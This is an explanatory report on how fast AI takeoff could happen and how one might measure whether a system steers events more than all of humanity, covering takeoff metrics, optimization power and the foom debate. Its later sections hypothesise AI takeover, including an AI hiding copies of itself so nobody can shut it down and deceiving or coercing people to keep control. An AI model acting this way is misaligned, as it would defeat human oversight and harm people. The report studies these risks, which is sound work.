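# Fast AI takeoff: how quickly one system could gain more power over events than all of humanity

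## What AI takeoff is and how its speed is measured

AI takeoff is the period between AI that roughly matches human ability and AI that far surpasses it. Some forecasters expect it to last hours or days, some expect decades, and some expect AI to become one more useful technology with no takeoff at all. A fast takeoff draws the most attention because a system that far surpassed human ability within hours, weeks or months might gain more power over events than all of humanity before anyone could respond.

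The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for a fast takeoff in 1965. The abstract of his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* quotes the passage at greater length. In the longer version, Good also says that the machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, and that someone would more likely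 than not build it before 2000.

The process behind the argument is now called recursive self-improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes it as a chain of AI systems in which each creates a successor that is better at intellectual work, including AI research. Ord uses the term broadly. It covers both a system that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system, and it includes cases where people still do almost all the research or where the gains soon fizzle out. On that definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun, since researchers have used AI to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices (the basic arithmetic of neural networks), to help write the code of new AI systems and to run experiments on them.

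Good took for granted that the loop would be strong enough to cause an explosion. If each system can build only a slightly better successor, and the margin shrinks every time, there is no explosion. The length of each round of improvement matters just as much. A system that gains 10% per round ends the year 10% better if a round takes a year, and about 140 times better if a round takes a week.

### Speed, timelines and continuity

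Good's predicted date passed without an ultraintelligent machine, so he was wrong about timelines, or how long advanced AI will take to arrive. Takeoff speed concerns what happens after it arrives, and a person can be wrong about one and right about the other. For example, someone might expect human-level AI in 2150 and superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) a week later.

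Today, it is probably more common to expect AI to advance soon but take off slowly than the reverse. Ten years ago, arguments about catastrophic risk from AI were often about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, was decades or a century away. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, observes that even relative sceptics of the risk now often expect AGI within ten or even five years. Cotra suspects that many of them also expect AI to take very long to transform the physical world. If so, their timelines have shortened a lot while their views on takeoff have hardly changed, and the old disagreement continues as one about takeoff speed.

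"Timelines" also needs an object: the time until what? Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six events that people have in mind when they use the word:

- the development of a system with some particular capability
- an impact on the physical world
- the moment when AI has taken over AI research and people are out of the loop
- the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out
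- a takeover that everyone can see
- human extinction

Some of these might be years apart. The point of no return could also pass before anything visible happens, and a forecast of the visible takeover would then badly overstate the time left to act.

Definitions can change a forecast more than evidence does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), cites a survey of AI researchers that gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. One would expect some delay before machines took over every job they could do, but 69 years is a long time. Some of the gap may come from the framing, since Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a single definition can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years. They do not think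 definitions explain all the disagreement, because people in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

A takeoff's continuity is separate from its speed. A takeoff is continuous if slightly smaller gains precede every large gain, however quickly they follow one another. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares a fast, continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where every spot is close in height to the spot a millimetre away, but skiing down would still be dangerous. For example, an AI whose ability on some scale doubles every month is about 4,000 times better after a year, and it has passed through every level on the way. A takeoff could also be discontinuous and slow, with one overnight jump and then decades of small improvements.

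*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes the speed of progress from its continuity. Discontinuity requires a switch to a new mode of growth, which would appear as a sudden jump in what AI can do or in how fast it improves. Progress can be fast without such a switch if it follows a single steep curve. Writers have often called the sudden jump "fast takeoff" and the smooth curve "slow takeoff", which has caused confusion. Astral Codex Ten points out that in graphs of the two, the "slow" curve is above the "fast" one at every date, because early AI systems on the smooth curve already speed up research, while on the other curve nothing accelerates until someone finds the key insight. It is better to use "fast" and "slow" only for how long takeoff lasts.

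### The rival measures

Measuring how long takeoff lasts requires a start and an end, and the main writers choose different ones. Sarma and colleagues distinguish technical capability from its deployment and from the transformation of society. Measures of takeoff cover a similar range, from what a system can do in a laboratory to what has changed outside it.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the classic measure of takeoff speed, which is the time a machine takes to rise from one level of capability to another. The takeoff begins when the machine reaches the human baseline, the effective intellectual ability of a representative adult with access to the information and technology of a developed country. It ends at what Bostrom calls strong superintelligence, a level vastly greater than the combined intellect of all humanity. Between the two is the "civilization baseline", where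 one system equals humanity's combined intellect. Bostrom fixes both baselines at roughly their 2014 level, so they do not rise as people get better tools. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, summarises his classes as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). A takeoff of three weeks falls between fast and moderate, but later writers mostly count it as fast.

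Bostrom's end point is the closest to the idea of one system having more power than all of humanity, but it is hard to observe. Nobody knows how to measure humanity's combined intellect, and if a system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, there may be no particular day when it reaches the human baseline.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replaces the baselines with a series of milestones, most of them tied to AI research, and has changed their definitions over time. Kokotajlo and Lifland (April 2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, defined a superhuman AI researcher, or SAR, as a system that does the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times faster and runs in 30 times as many copies as the company has human researchers. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) omits these multiples from its short definition, which describes a SAR as an AI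 that can fully automate AI research and make human researchers obsolete. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that a company has a SAR roughly when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. A SAR date given in early 2025 therefore refers to a slightly different event from one given in late 2026, and the later definition looks easier to meet.

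The next milestone for general ability is top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Above that is superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project requires to be ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. For a parallel milestone in AI research, Kokotajlo and Lifland measure such gaps in doublings. If the best researcher's labour is worth four times the median researcher's, which is two doublings, the AI's labour must be worth four doublings more than the best researcher's, or sixteen times as much. The AI Futures Project's definition compares the AI with individual people, while Bostrom's strong superintelligence has to exceed everyone put together. A takeoff could therefore be over by the first definition and still in progress by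 Bostrom's.

On this ladder, takeoff typically takes months but can take much longer. The 2025 forecast assumed that AI would match the best human coders in March 2027. From there, its median dates were July 2027 for the SAR and April 2028 for superintelligence, nine months later. The later model's simulations range from a takeoff of months to an intelligence explosion that peters out until more computing power is available. Some measures start lower on the ladder. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on agreements to restrain AI development, measures takeoff from the Automated Coder (a system that automates machine-learning engineering) to TED-AI. The paper's figure is 18 months if a laboratory goes at full speed, with half of its computing power on capability research.

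In a January 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimates the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. This period ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. The 20% refers to tasks, though popular accounts often say "20% of jobs", and even a plumber's job includes cognitive tasks. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the change and could complete it within a year if they prioritised it. "Automate" means that enough computing power exists to run a copy of the AI for every person it would replace.

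Davidson admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving vehicles might be enough to reach a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for human labour, so automating a fifth of that labour is worth some $10 trillion a year. Davidson's simulations gave a median of 2.9 years from 20% to full automation, with one run in ten below 0.8 years and one in ten above 12.5. Davidson's best guess is that superintelligence would then follow in less than a year. Davidson chose to measure the period before full automation because the larger disagreement seemed to be about how long the world would live with AI that is below human level but already has enormous effects.

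In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed measuring takeoff speed by world economic output. By this measure, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than two decades. AI Impacts looked for past cases where output doubled over some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. A fast takeoff would therefore be the first such case in about five thousand years, although output figures for the Neolithic are rough.

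This test is attractive because statisticians already collect the data, but output can lag far behind AI capabilities. Davidson, who considered a growth measure, warns that capabilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks delay the effect on output. A new technology can also reduce output at first, while firms spend their effort on reorganising around it. People could lose control of events before growth picked up. The test also depends on the order of two events, which makes it sensitive to timelines. If superintelligence arrives before weaker systems have had time to spread through the economy, the takeoff counts as fast, even if laboratories developed it gradually.

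Cotra also looks at the physical world, but measures technology instead of money. The baseline is the average pace of discovery and improvement over roughly the last twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. Cotra asks how many years of progress at that pace each calendar year would bring if AI automated all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields, say in 2028. In Cotra's fast version, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology barely advances, and then produces in months, weeks or days what would have taken people centuries. In the slow version, the feedback loop has to include factories and chip plants as well as software, so signs of it appear in the physical world before the science is fully automated, and the world becomes unrecognisable over a few years. In the version Cotra attributes to most sceptics, research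 speeds up modestly, or AI only keeps it from slowing down.

| Measure | Start | End | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's classes | AI matches a representative adult | AI vastly exceeds humanity's combined intellect | Fast: minutes to days. Moderate: months or years. Slow: decades or centuries |
| Milestones of the AI Futures Project | SAR: AI makes human AI researchers obsolete | TED-AI, then superintelligence | Months in the fastest simulations; in others it stalls until computing power grows |
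| 20% to 100% of tasks, from Davidson | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks by value | AI could readily automate all of them | Median of about 3 years |
| Christiano's output test | No fixed start; look for a four-year doubling of world output | First one-year doubling | Slow if the four-year doubling comes first, otherwise fast |
| Physical technology, from Cotra | AI automates all intellectual work in the physical technologies | No fixed end; count years of progress per calendar year | Fast: centuries of progress within months or less. Slow: a transformed world within years |

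### One trajectory on three measures

In an invented example, AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2030. One company has a SAR in March 2033 and TED-AI in July. By October, its systems need so little compute that the world's existing chips could run enough copies to do all human cognitive work. The company has superintelligence in December 2033.

On the AI Futures Project's ladder, the step from SAR to TED-AI takes four months and the whole takeoff takes nine months. On Davidson's measure, takeoff lasts three years and nine months, from January 2030 to October 2033, and ends before superintelligence arrives. Both figures can be correct because they are based on different definitions of takeoff.

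Applying Christiano's test also requires knowing how the economy grows in the meantime. The table shows two possibilities, with world output at the end of 2029 set to 100.

| Year | Growth if firms adopt AI late | Output at year's end | Growth if firms adopt AI early | Output at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4% | 104 | 4% | 104 |
| 2031 | 6% | 110 | 10% | 114 |
| 2032 | 9% | 120 | 15% | 132 |
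| 2033 | 14% | 137 | 25% | 164 |
| 2034 | 40% | 192 | 40% | 230 |
| 2035 | 110% | 403 | 110% | 483 |

In both cases, the first calendar year in which output doubles is 2035, so the takeoff is slow if output doubled over any four-year period that ended by the end of 2034. With late adoption, the fastest four-year growth before 2035 runs from the end of 2030 to the end of 2034. Output rises from 104 to 192 in that period, short of the 208 needed to double, so the takeoff is fast. With early adoption, output rises from 104 to 230 over the same four years, so the takeoff is slow. The company reaches each of its milestones on the same date in both cases. The classification differs only because other firms start using the weaker systems of 2031 to 2033 sooner in the early-adoption case.

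## What it means for a system to steer more than all of humanity

Bostrom defines the end of takeoff by comparing an AI's intellect with humanity's. But a system with the greater intellect could still have little influence on events, for example if nobody consults the computer it runs on. This report is about steering power, the ability to bring about outcomes that rank high in one's own preferences and would otherwise be unlikely. In two 2008 essays, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a way to measure this ability.

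### Optimization power

Yudkowsky's measure, called optimization power, starts from a preference ordering, which is a person, group or machine's ranking of outcomes from best to worst. The ranking doesn't need to show how much better one outcome is than another. The measure also requires a space of possible outcomes, with a weight for each. If there are finitely many outcomes and they have equal weight, we can just count them.

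The next step is to look at what actually happened. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high, including the actual one, and divide by the number of all outcomes. This gives the chance that a random pick would have turned out as well. Such chances can be extremely small. As Yudkowsky points out, someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. The last step is therefore to take the logarithm to base 2 and reverse its sign, which gives a number of bits:

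optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Each extra bit halves the size of the target. An optimizer with 1 bit has reached an outcome in the best half of all possible outcomes, and one with 20 bits has reached an outcome in about the best millionth.

The measure reflects a way of predicting results from a system's goals. Someone playing chess against a strong computer cannot predict its moves, but can be confident that it will win. Yudkowsky thinks it is useful to treat something as an optimizer when the result is easier to predict from its goals than from its internal state.

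Suppose that the next twenty years could go in 1,024 equally weighted ways, and that humanity and an AI rank them very differently. Without the AI, humanity would get its eighth-best outcome. With the AI, the outcome is second-best for the AI and 512th-best for humanity.

| World | Ranking | Place of the actual outcome | Share at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | Humanity's | 8th | 8 in 1,024, or 1/128 | 7 |
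| With the AI | The AI's | 2nd | 2 in 1,024, or 1/512 | 9 |
| With the AI | Humanity's | 512th | 512 in 1,024, or 1/2 | 1 |

The AI's target is a quarter of the size of the one people would have hit without it, but humanity's fall from 7 bits to 1 is more informative. Half the time, a randomly chosen outcome would have been at least as good for people, so all their efforts have had no visible effect on how good the result is for them. The AI is steering in the sense that its ranking of outcomes is more useful than humanity's for predicting this world.

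The example depends on a conflict between the AI's ranking and humanity's. If one outcome were second-best for the AI and eighth-best for humanity, the scores would be 9 and 7 whether the AI had steered the world there or people had done so and the AI happened to like the result. To find out who was steering, one would have to work out what would have happened without the AI and what would have happened without people.

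### Predicting and steering

Steering is central to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they define intelligence by the work it does, much as an engine is anything that turns other forms of energy into motion. They divide that work into predicting what will happen and steering towards some outcomes rather than others. The stock market is an example of prediction in a narrow domain, and the chess program Stockfish is an example of steering.

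Reality provides a common standard for predictions, so good predictors with the same information tend to agree. Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to the truth encourages exaggeration. If a forecaster is 80% sure that the sky is blue, claiming 100% scores 0.8 on average, while honestly claiming 80% scores 0.68. Scoring by the logarithm of the probability given to the truth removes this incentive. It also gives the same total whether the forecaster treats the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two.

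Agents that are good at steering need not agree on where to steer. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled and want opposite things. More data and computing power can correct an AI's mistaken predictions, but they do not bring its goals closer to what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about conflicting rankings like those in the example because they expect that an AI could become much more capable without coming to share human aims.

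Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book, objects that this definition merges understanding with acting. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without being able to clear it. Steering also takes feedback, memory, persistent goals and a means of acting on the world. The reviewer argues that defining intelligence to include steering makes any sufficiently intelligent system a world-shaping agent by definition, so the book assumes what it needed to prove.

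Yudkowsky and Soares answer that predicting and steering are distinct in theory but hard to separate in a real machine. To predict the physical world well, a system may have to develop theories, design experiments, and change its plans if, for example, it discovers halfway through that it needs stronger magnets. They count even choosing what to think about next as a form of steering. They do not mind if others define intelligence differently, since their book's claims are about machines that both predict and steer. Reason replies that a weather model able to run experiments would make better forecasts but would still not control the weather.

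The reviewer is right that no definition can show that good predictors will have goals of their own. The answer about experiments also proves less than Yudkowsky and Soares need, because running an experiment requires control of a laboratory, not of the world. But the review's description of language models as prediction without steering is out of date. In 2026, Cotra described coding agents that run for a long time, start other agents and give them instructions. Neither side's argument counts against optimization power as a measure, because optimization power depends on results, so a system that understands everything but influences nothing will score no better than chance.

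### Problems with the measure

The example gave every outcome equal weight, and the scores depend heavily on that choice. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) instead weights each outcome by its default probability, which is how likely it is if the agent does nothing. A score of two bits then means that the default chance of doing at least that well was one in four. If the AI's two favourite outcomes already had a combined one-in-four chance before anyone built it, its score drops from 9 bits to 2, even though the result is the same. One commenter thinks that finding the right default is the entire problem. Getting a taco scores few bits in Berkeley, where it is easy, and many in a desert, where it is hard.

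Comparing an AI with humanity requires two defaults. The AI's default is a world with people but without that AI, which is fairly easy to imagine. Humanity's default is a world where people do nothing, in which almost everyone would die within a year. Measured against that default, humanity scores a huge number of bits just for carrying on as usual, while the AI scores bits only for what it changes, so an AI could rule the world and still have the lower score.

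The number of bits also depends on how many outcomes are possible. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader imagines a program that has to output ten million binary digits with no two adjacent digits alike. Only two sequences qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code are enough. A program that has to produce a pleasant song of the same length scores fewer bits for a much harder job, because many more sequences would do. Yudkowsky replied that the first problem looks easy only to someone who sees the trick, and is harder for a searcher who tries sequences at random. He concluded that what impresses people is a more complicated quantity than optimization power. If so, a large score does not imply a large ability.

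A small score also doesn't imply a small ability. Another reader describes an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads. It can never score much more than 1 bit, since about half of the possible outcomes satisfy that goal. It would get the same score if it vaporised the coin and then surrounded the sun with solar collectors to power endless checks that the coin was gone, even though people could lose everything as a result. This is another reason to look at how far humanity's own score falls as well as how high the AI's score is.

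Humanity's total cannot be found by adding up everyone's bits. Bits add up when the matters are independent, so getting a one-in-four outcome in one matter (2 bits) and a one-in-eight outcome in another (3 bits) is equivalent to getting a one-in-32 outcome in both together (5 bits). If eight billion people each get their favourite of eight possible breakfasts, that is 3 bits each and 24 billion bits in total, but an AI would not have to match that figure to control every army and power station. When people act on the same matter, their bits do not add up. A thousand people who campaign for the same one-in-eight outcome and get it have 3 bits between them, not 3,000. The AI and humanity therefore have to be compared on one common set of outcomes, and someone has to decide which outcomes are important enough to include.

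### Intelligence, resources and position

The economist Robin Hanson objected at once that wealth and power also allow people to achieve unlikely goals. A later reader gave the example of a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot would have far more optimization power than Einstein, but nobody would call the idiot more intelligent. Conversely, a brilliant AI that has sensors but no internet connection, no robot arm and no one to talk to cannot steer anything.

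Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is *efficient* optimization, so the bits should be divided by the resources used. Hanson thought this made little sense and suggested using economists' production functions instead, which relate output to each of several inputs. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky admitted that the division was hand-waving. If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratio is the same, but the second is probably the better design. We may only be able to call one mind more intelligent than another when it does better with the same resources, which leaves many pairs unranked. Yudkowsky also accepted that nobody can calculate exact optimization power for a real-world problem.

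The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raises a similar objection in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, Patel writes, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks that power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get many people to cooperate, and that training AI to be good at tasks such as coding is not strongly correlated with it. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, though a country with many inventors like him built a global empire. A reader replied that an AI could run as thousands of nearly identical copies that pursue their goals together, and so might have the advantages of a country rather than a lone inventor.

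These objections are serious if optimization power is supposed to measure intelligence. They matter much less if the question is who controls events, because control depends partly on money, machines and authority. A score then applies to a system in a particular position. The same AI might have almost no steering power on an isolated computer and a great deal once a government has put it in charge of its power grid. An AI's steering power could therefore jump overnight without any gain in intelligence, because people gave it more to control.

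A system's position also makes it hard to tell how much of a result to credit to the system itself. A nuclear power station is the product of an economy and a history of science. Yudkowsky agreed when a reader raised this point, and it is why he prefers to speak of "optimization processes" rather than optimizers. An AI that took over such a station would not have had to find the station's design among all possible arrangements of steel and concrete. Much of what the AI could do in its first weeks would depend on optimization that people had already done.

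### Why humanity is hard to score

The measure requires a preference ordering, and humanity may not have one. Suppose a third of people rank three possible futures in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Humanity as a whole has no favorite future, so asking how close the world came to it is meaningless. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky says that when a process has circular preferences like these, one cannot interpret its movement around the circle as optimization.

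Most real disagreements are less neat, but the problem is common. When one country wins a war or one party wins an election, some people have steered successfully against others, so humanity's score for the result is undefined rather than low. People also produce large effects that nobody aimed at. A review in Reason points out that no individual controls markets, yet they predict scarcity through prices and direct resources to where people value them most. The reviewer expects markets and societies to constrain any AI, which would be acting among many others rather than solving a problem alone.

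People agree much more about a few broad outcomes. Almost everyone would rank human extinction near the bottom, and probably also a future in which people permanently lose any say over what happens. Humanity has something close to a common ranking of outcomes grouped this coarsely. Comparing humanity's influence with an AI's makes the most sense at this level, although it cannot settle who has more influence over narrower matters, such as next year's trade policy.

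Even when people share an aim, they coordinate imperfectly. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played chess over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves with the help of several strong young players. The team played far better than its members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. The team had thousands of times as many brain cells as Kasparov, but it had no way to copy its best player's understanding into everyone else's head. However, Kasparov could read the forum where the team discussed its plans, so the game is weak evidence about how well crowds think.

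Humanity's steering power depends on whether people are behaving as usual or have noticed a threat and united against it. An AI might control 5% of the world's money, computers and labour and devote all of it to one plan, while people spend the other 95% on millions of projects, many of which work against one another. The AI might get its way on everything that matters to its plan while nobody recognises the plan, then lose badly once governments act together. The claim that an AI could outsteer all of humanity is much stronger if it means a humanity united against the AI, and if that stronger claim were true, people would have no remedy.

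### Practical tests

Nobody can calculate the scores, so people who forecast AI takeover tend to look for events or abilities instead, such as the overthrow of a government, survival without human labour, a decisive strategic advantage and the point of no return. Some of these require a much more capable system than others.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has fewer than a thousand soldiers, so a few battalions are a tiny part of a large army and an even smaller part of humanity. A system that could replace those soldiers, or hack existing military robots, might pass the test of overthrowing a government while remaining much weaker than the rest of the world. Forethought is mainly concerned with small groups of people who use AI to seize power. Then the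 people are steering, unless the AI has its own aims and achieves them against the group's wishes.

Cotra proposes a test of AI self-sufficiency in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (January 2026). An AI population, including its physical infrastructure, passes if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings, mine high-purity quartz, turn it into wafers and chips, and find substitutes when materials ran out. An AI clever enough to do all this could still fail if people had not yet given it enough robots. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years, but expects a period when nobody is sure whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable.

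In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra calls self-sufficiency a "pretty late milestone" and suggests weaker versions based on how many people an AI population needs and whether they must be experts or could be anyone able to follow the AI's directions. Cotra expects at least one of these to matter more for policy than full self-sufficiency.

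A decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on everyone else, including other AI systems. An AI could steer events more than a united humanity and still lack this advantage because a rival AI was just as strong. The advantage is also an ability, which a system might hold for years without using. Optimization power in Yudkowsky's sense is a property of results, so it would not reflect an unused advantage.

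No one has a direct test for this kind of lead, but Cotra offers a sign that would be hard to dispute. A later piece in Planned Obsolescence describes three stages in the automation of a sector. At *adequacy*, machines can keep the sector going without people, even if slowly. At *parity*, removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the people. At *supremacy*, removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner now holds a computer back. Supremacy in the production of AI, from mines and power plants to chips, would require so many physical and scientific skills that Cotra expects people would be useless in any contest over physical outcomes. Every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could trivially take over the world if they wanted to.

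The earlier stages are weaker evidence of control. Cotra estimates that farm yields would fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, but farmers still decide what to plant. Similarly, an economy could depend on AI for most of its output while people still chose what the AI worked on. Dependence gives an AI steering power only if the AI uses that dependence to get something people would otherwise have refused.

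The point of no return is when human decisions can no longer change who controls the outcome. It depends on people's remaining options, so there may be no event that marks it. A post by EleutherAI, a research group, summarises two accounts of how people could gradually lose control. In Christiano's account, people slowly lose the ability to check whether AI systems are giving them what they want, while patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence spread through those systems. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how ordinary incentives could erode human control step by step, even if every AI does what its designers intended. On accounts like these, the world could pass the point of no return without any single system having a decisive strategic advantage.

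Overthrowing a government is probably the first of these tests a system could pass, at least against a weak state with a small army. Other governments could still respond, so this would not settle who controls the world. If the AI has aims of its own that people cannot change, the point of no return comes no later than its decisive strategic advantage, because from then on it can impose those aims. It may come earlier. For example, an AI might have hidden copies of itself in so many places that nobody could shut it down, but still need months to become strong enough to defeat an army.

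Self-sufficiency has no fixed place in this order. Robots could run the whole chip industry while people remained firmly in charge. Cotra thinks an AI could also take over and keep robust control while people still did essential physical work for it, because it had deceived or forced them. The only firm constraint is that an AI can't survive killing everyone unless it is already self-sufficient. People who wait for a fully automated chip industry before worrying about a takeover might therefore start worrying only after it has happened.

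## The case for a leap within hours to weeks

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of the view that one AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks or even hours. He argued for it in late 2008 in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts. "Foom" is their name for such a leap.

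In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make Good's argument more exact. He asked how much ability an AI gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself, and compared the answer to what nuclear engineers call k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in a pile of uranium. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

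An AI with a k below 1 would fizzle. For example, its gains might grow only with the base-10 logarithm of its effort. If 1,000 units of effort gain it 3 units of ability, adding those 3 units to its effort raises the gain only to 3.001, and further rounds add almost nothing. With a k slightly above 1, AI would gradually speed up the growth of the whole world economy, which is roughly the view Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson. A fast takeoff requires a k well above 1 and short rounds. Yudkowsky gives several arguments that AI could meet these conditions, some much stronger than others.

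### Improving the improver

Farming, science and computers each made later discoveries easier, but nobody could use them to enlarge their own brain, speed up their neurons or rewrite the way they learn. An AI could make comparable changes to itself, so each improvement would make it better at finding the next one. Yudkowsky therefore expects an AI to progress much faster than humanity has.

Suppose a team of fixed ability finds one improvement a month, or twelve in a year. If each improvement also makes the team 10% faster, the twelfth arrives after seven and a half months and the twenty-fourth before the end of the tenth month. This relies on the large assumption that improvements do not get harder to find.

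Hanson asked why this was more plausible than earlier attempts to use tools to build better tools. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team understood computers, the most powerful invention of the century, better than almost anyone else and used its own tools to make better ones. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to taking over anything. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

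Yudkowsky replied that the difference lay in "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs or changes its structure. Engelbart's mouse helped his engineers but did not change their brains. This is a good reason not to treat Engelbart as a fair test of self-improving AI, but it leaves the point about small insights unanswered. If better AI also depends on thousands of them, a single system would have to do the work of a whole research community, however deeply it could change itself.

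Yudkowsky framed this argument for a program that could read and rewrite its own source code. Today's AI systems are neural networks, whose abilities lie in billions of numbers adjusted by an automatic training process. Nobody, including the AI, can simply read these numbers and write in an improvement. But an AI can still do AI research and help train its successor. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three steps: more capable AI provides more research labour, this labour increases total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still weaken the second step, and considers an explosion "far from inevitable". The loop therefore also applies to trained networks, but each round may now include a long training run.

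### Crossing a threshold

Another objection, from Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, is that some AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before any AI is great at it, so the world should see the change coming. In an online discussion of the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky answered that even simple feedback loops do not behave so smoothly. If each neutron in a nuclear pile gives rise to an average of 0.999 neutrons in the next round, a million neutrons shrink to about 45 after 10,000 rounds, but if the average is 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion.

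The physicist Enrico Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach the threshold between its 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks. The team left neutron-absorbing rods in the pile while they added the 57th layer, then pulled one out a little at a time. At each step the neutron level rose and then settled. After the last step it kept doubling every two minutes, and it had increased about 16,000-fold by the time they shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

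The pile's k was only 1.0006, and the reaction was slow because 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k, and the same fourteen doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds. For AI, the equivalent of a delayed neutron is a gain that must wait for something slow, such as a new chip factory. Yudkowsky's explosion requires an AI that can keep growing on quick gains alone, from better software and existing chips.

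An hour before the reaction in Fermi's pile sustained itself, the pile was almost critical but still useless as a source of power. Yudkowsky expects self-improving AI to follow the same pattern, with weaker versions that don't last long enough or have enough effect to matter. However, Fermi could see on his instruments that the pile was nearing the threshold. With a steady supply of stray neutrons, the reaction settles at a level proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − k), where k is the multiplication factor, so the level rises tenfold as k goes from 0.9 to 0.99 and tenfold again at 0.999. Yudkowsky answers that Fermi understood uranium, whereas nobody understands thinking well enough to say which changes to make or how large they should be. He also says he isn't arguing by analogy. The pile shows that a smooth change in a cause can have an abrupt effect, but it doesn't show that AI research has such a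 threshold.

It also doesn't show how long AI would spend near one. In the discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky suggested that mediocre self-improvement would precede great self-improvement by a month, or possibly an hour. His reason was that people went from being mediocre at improving their mental systems to barely being able to build AI in about 10,000 years, a very short time in evolutionary terms. Scaling that period to the history of AI gives roughly a month. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago, and 10,000 years is one six-hundredth of that. One six-hundredth of the seventy years since AI research began is about six weeks. But there is little reason to think that AI development will pass through its stages in the same proportions as human evolution. On Ord's broad definition, AI has already been mediocre at improving AI for much longer than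 a month. Yudkowsky could reply that the month should be counted only from when AI can run the self-improvement loop without people.

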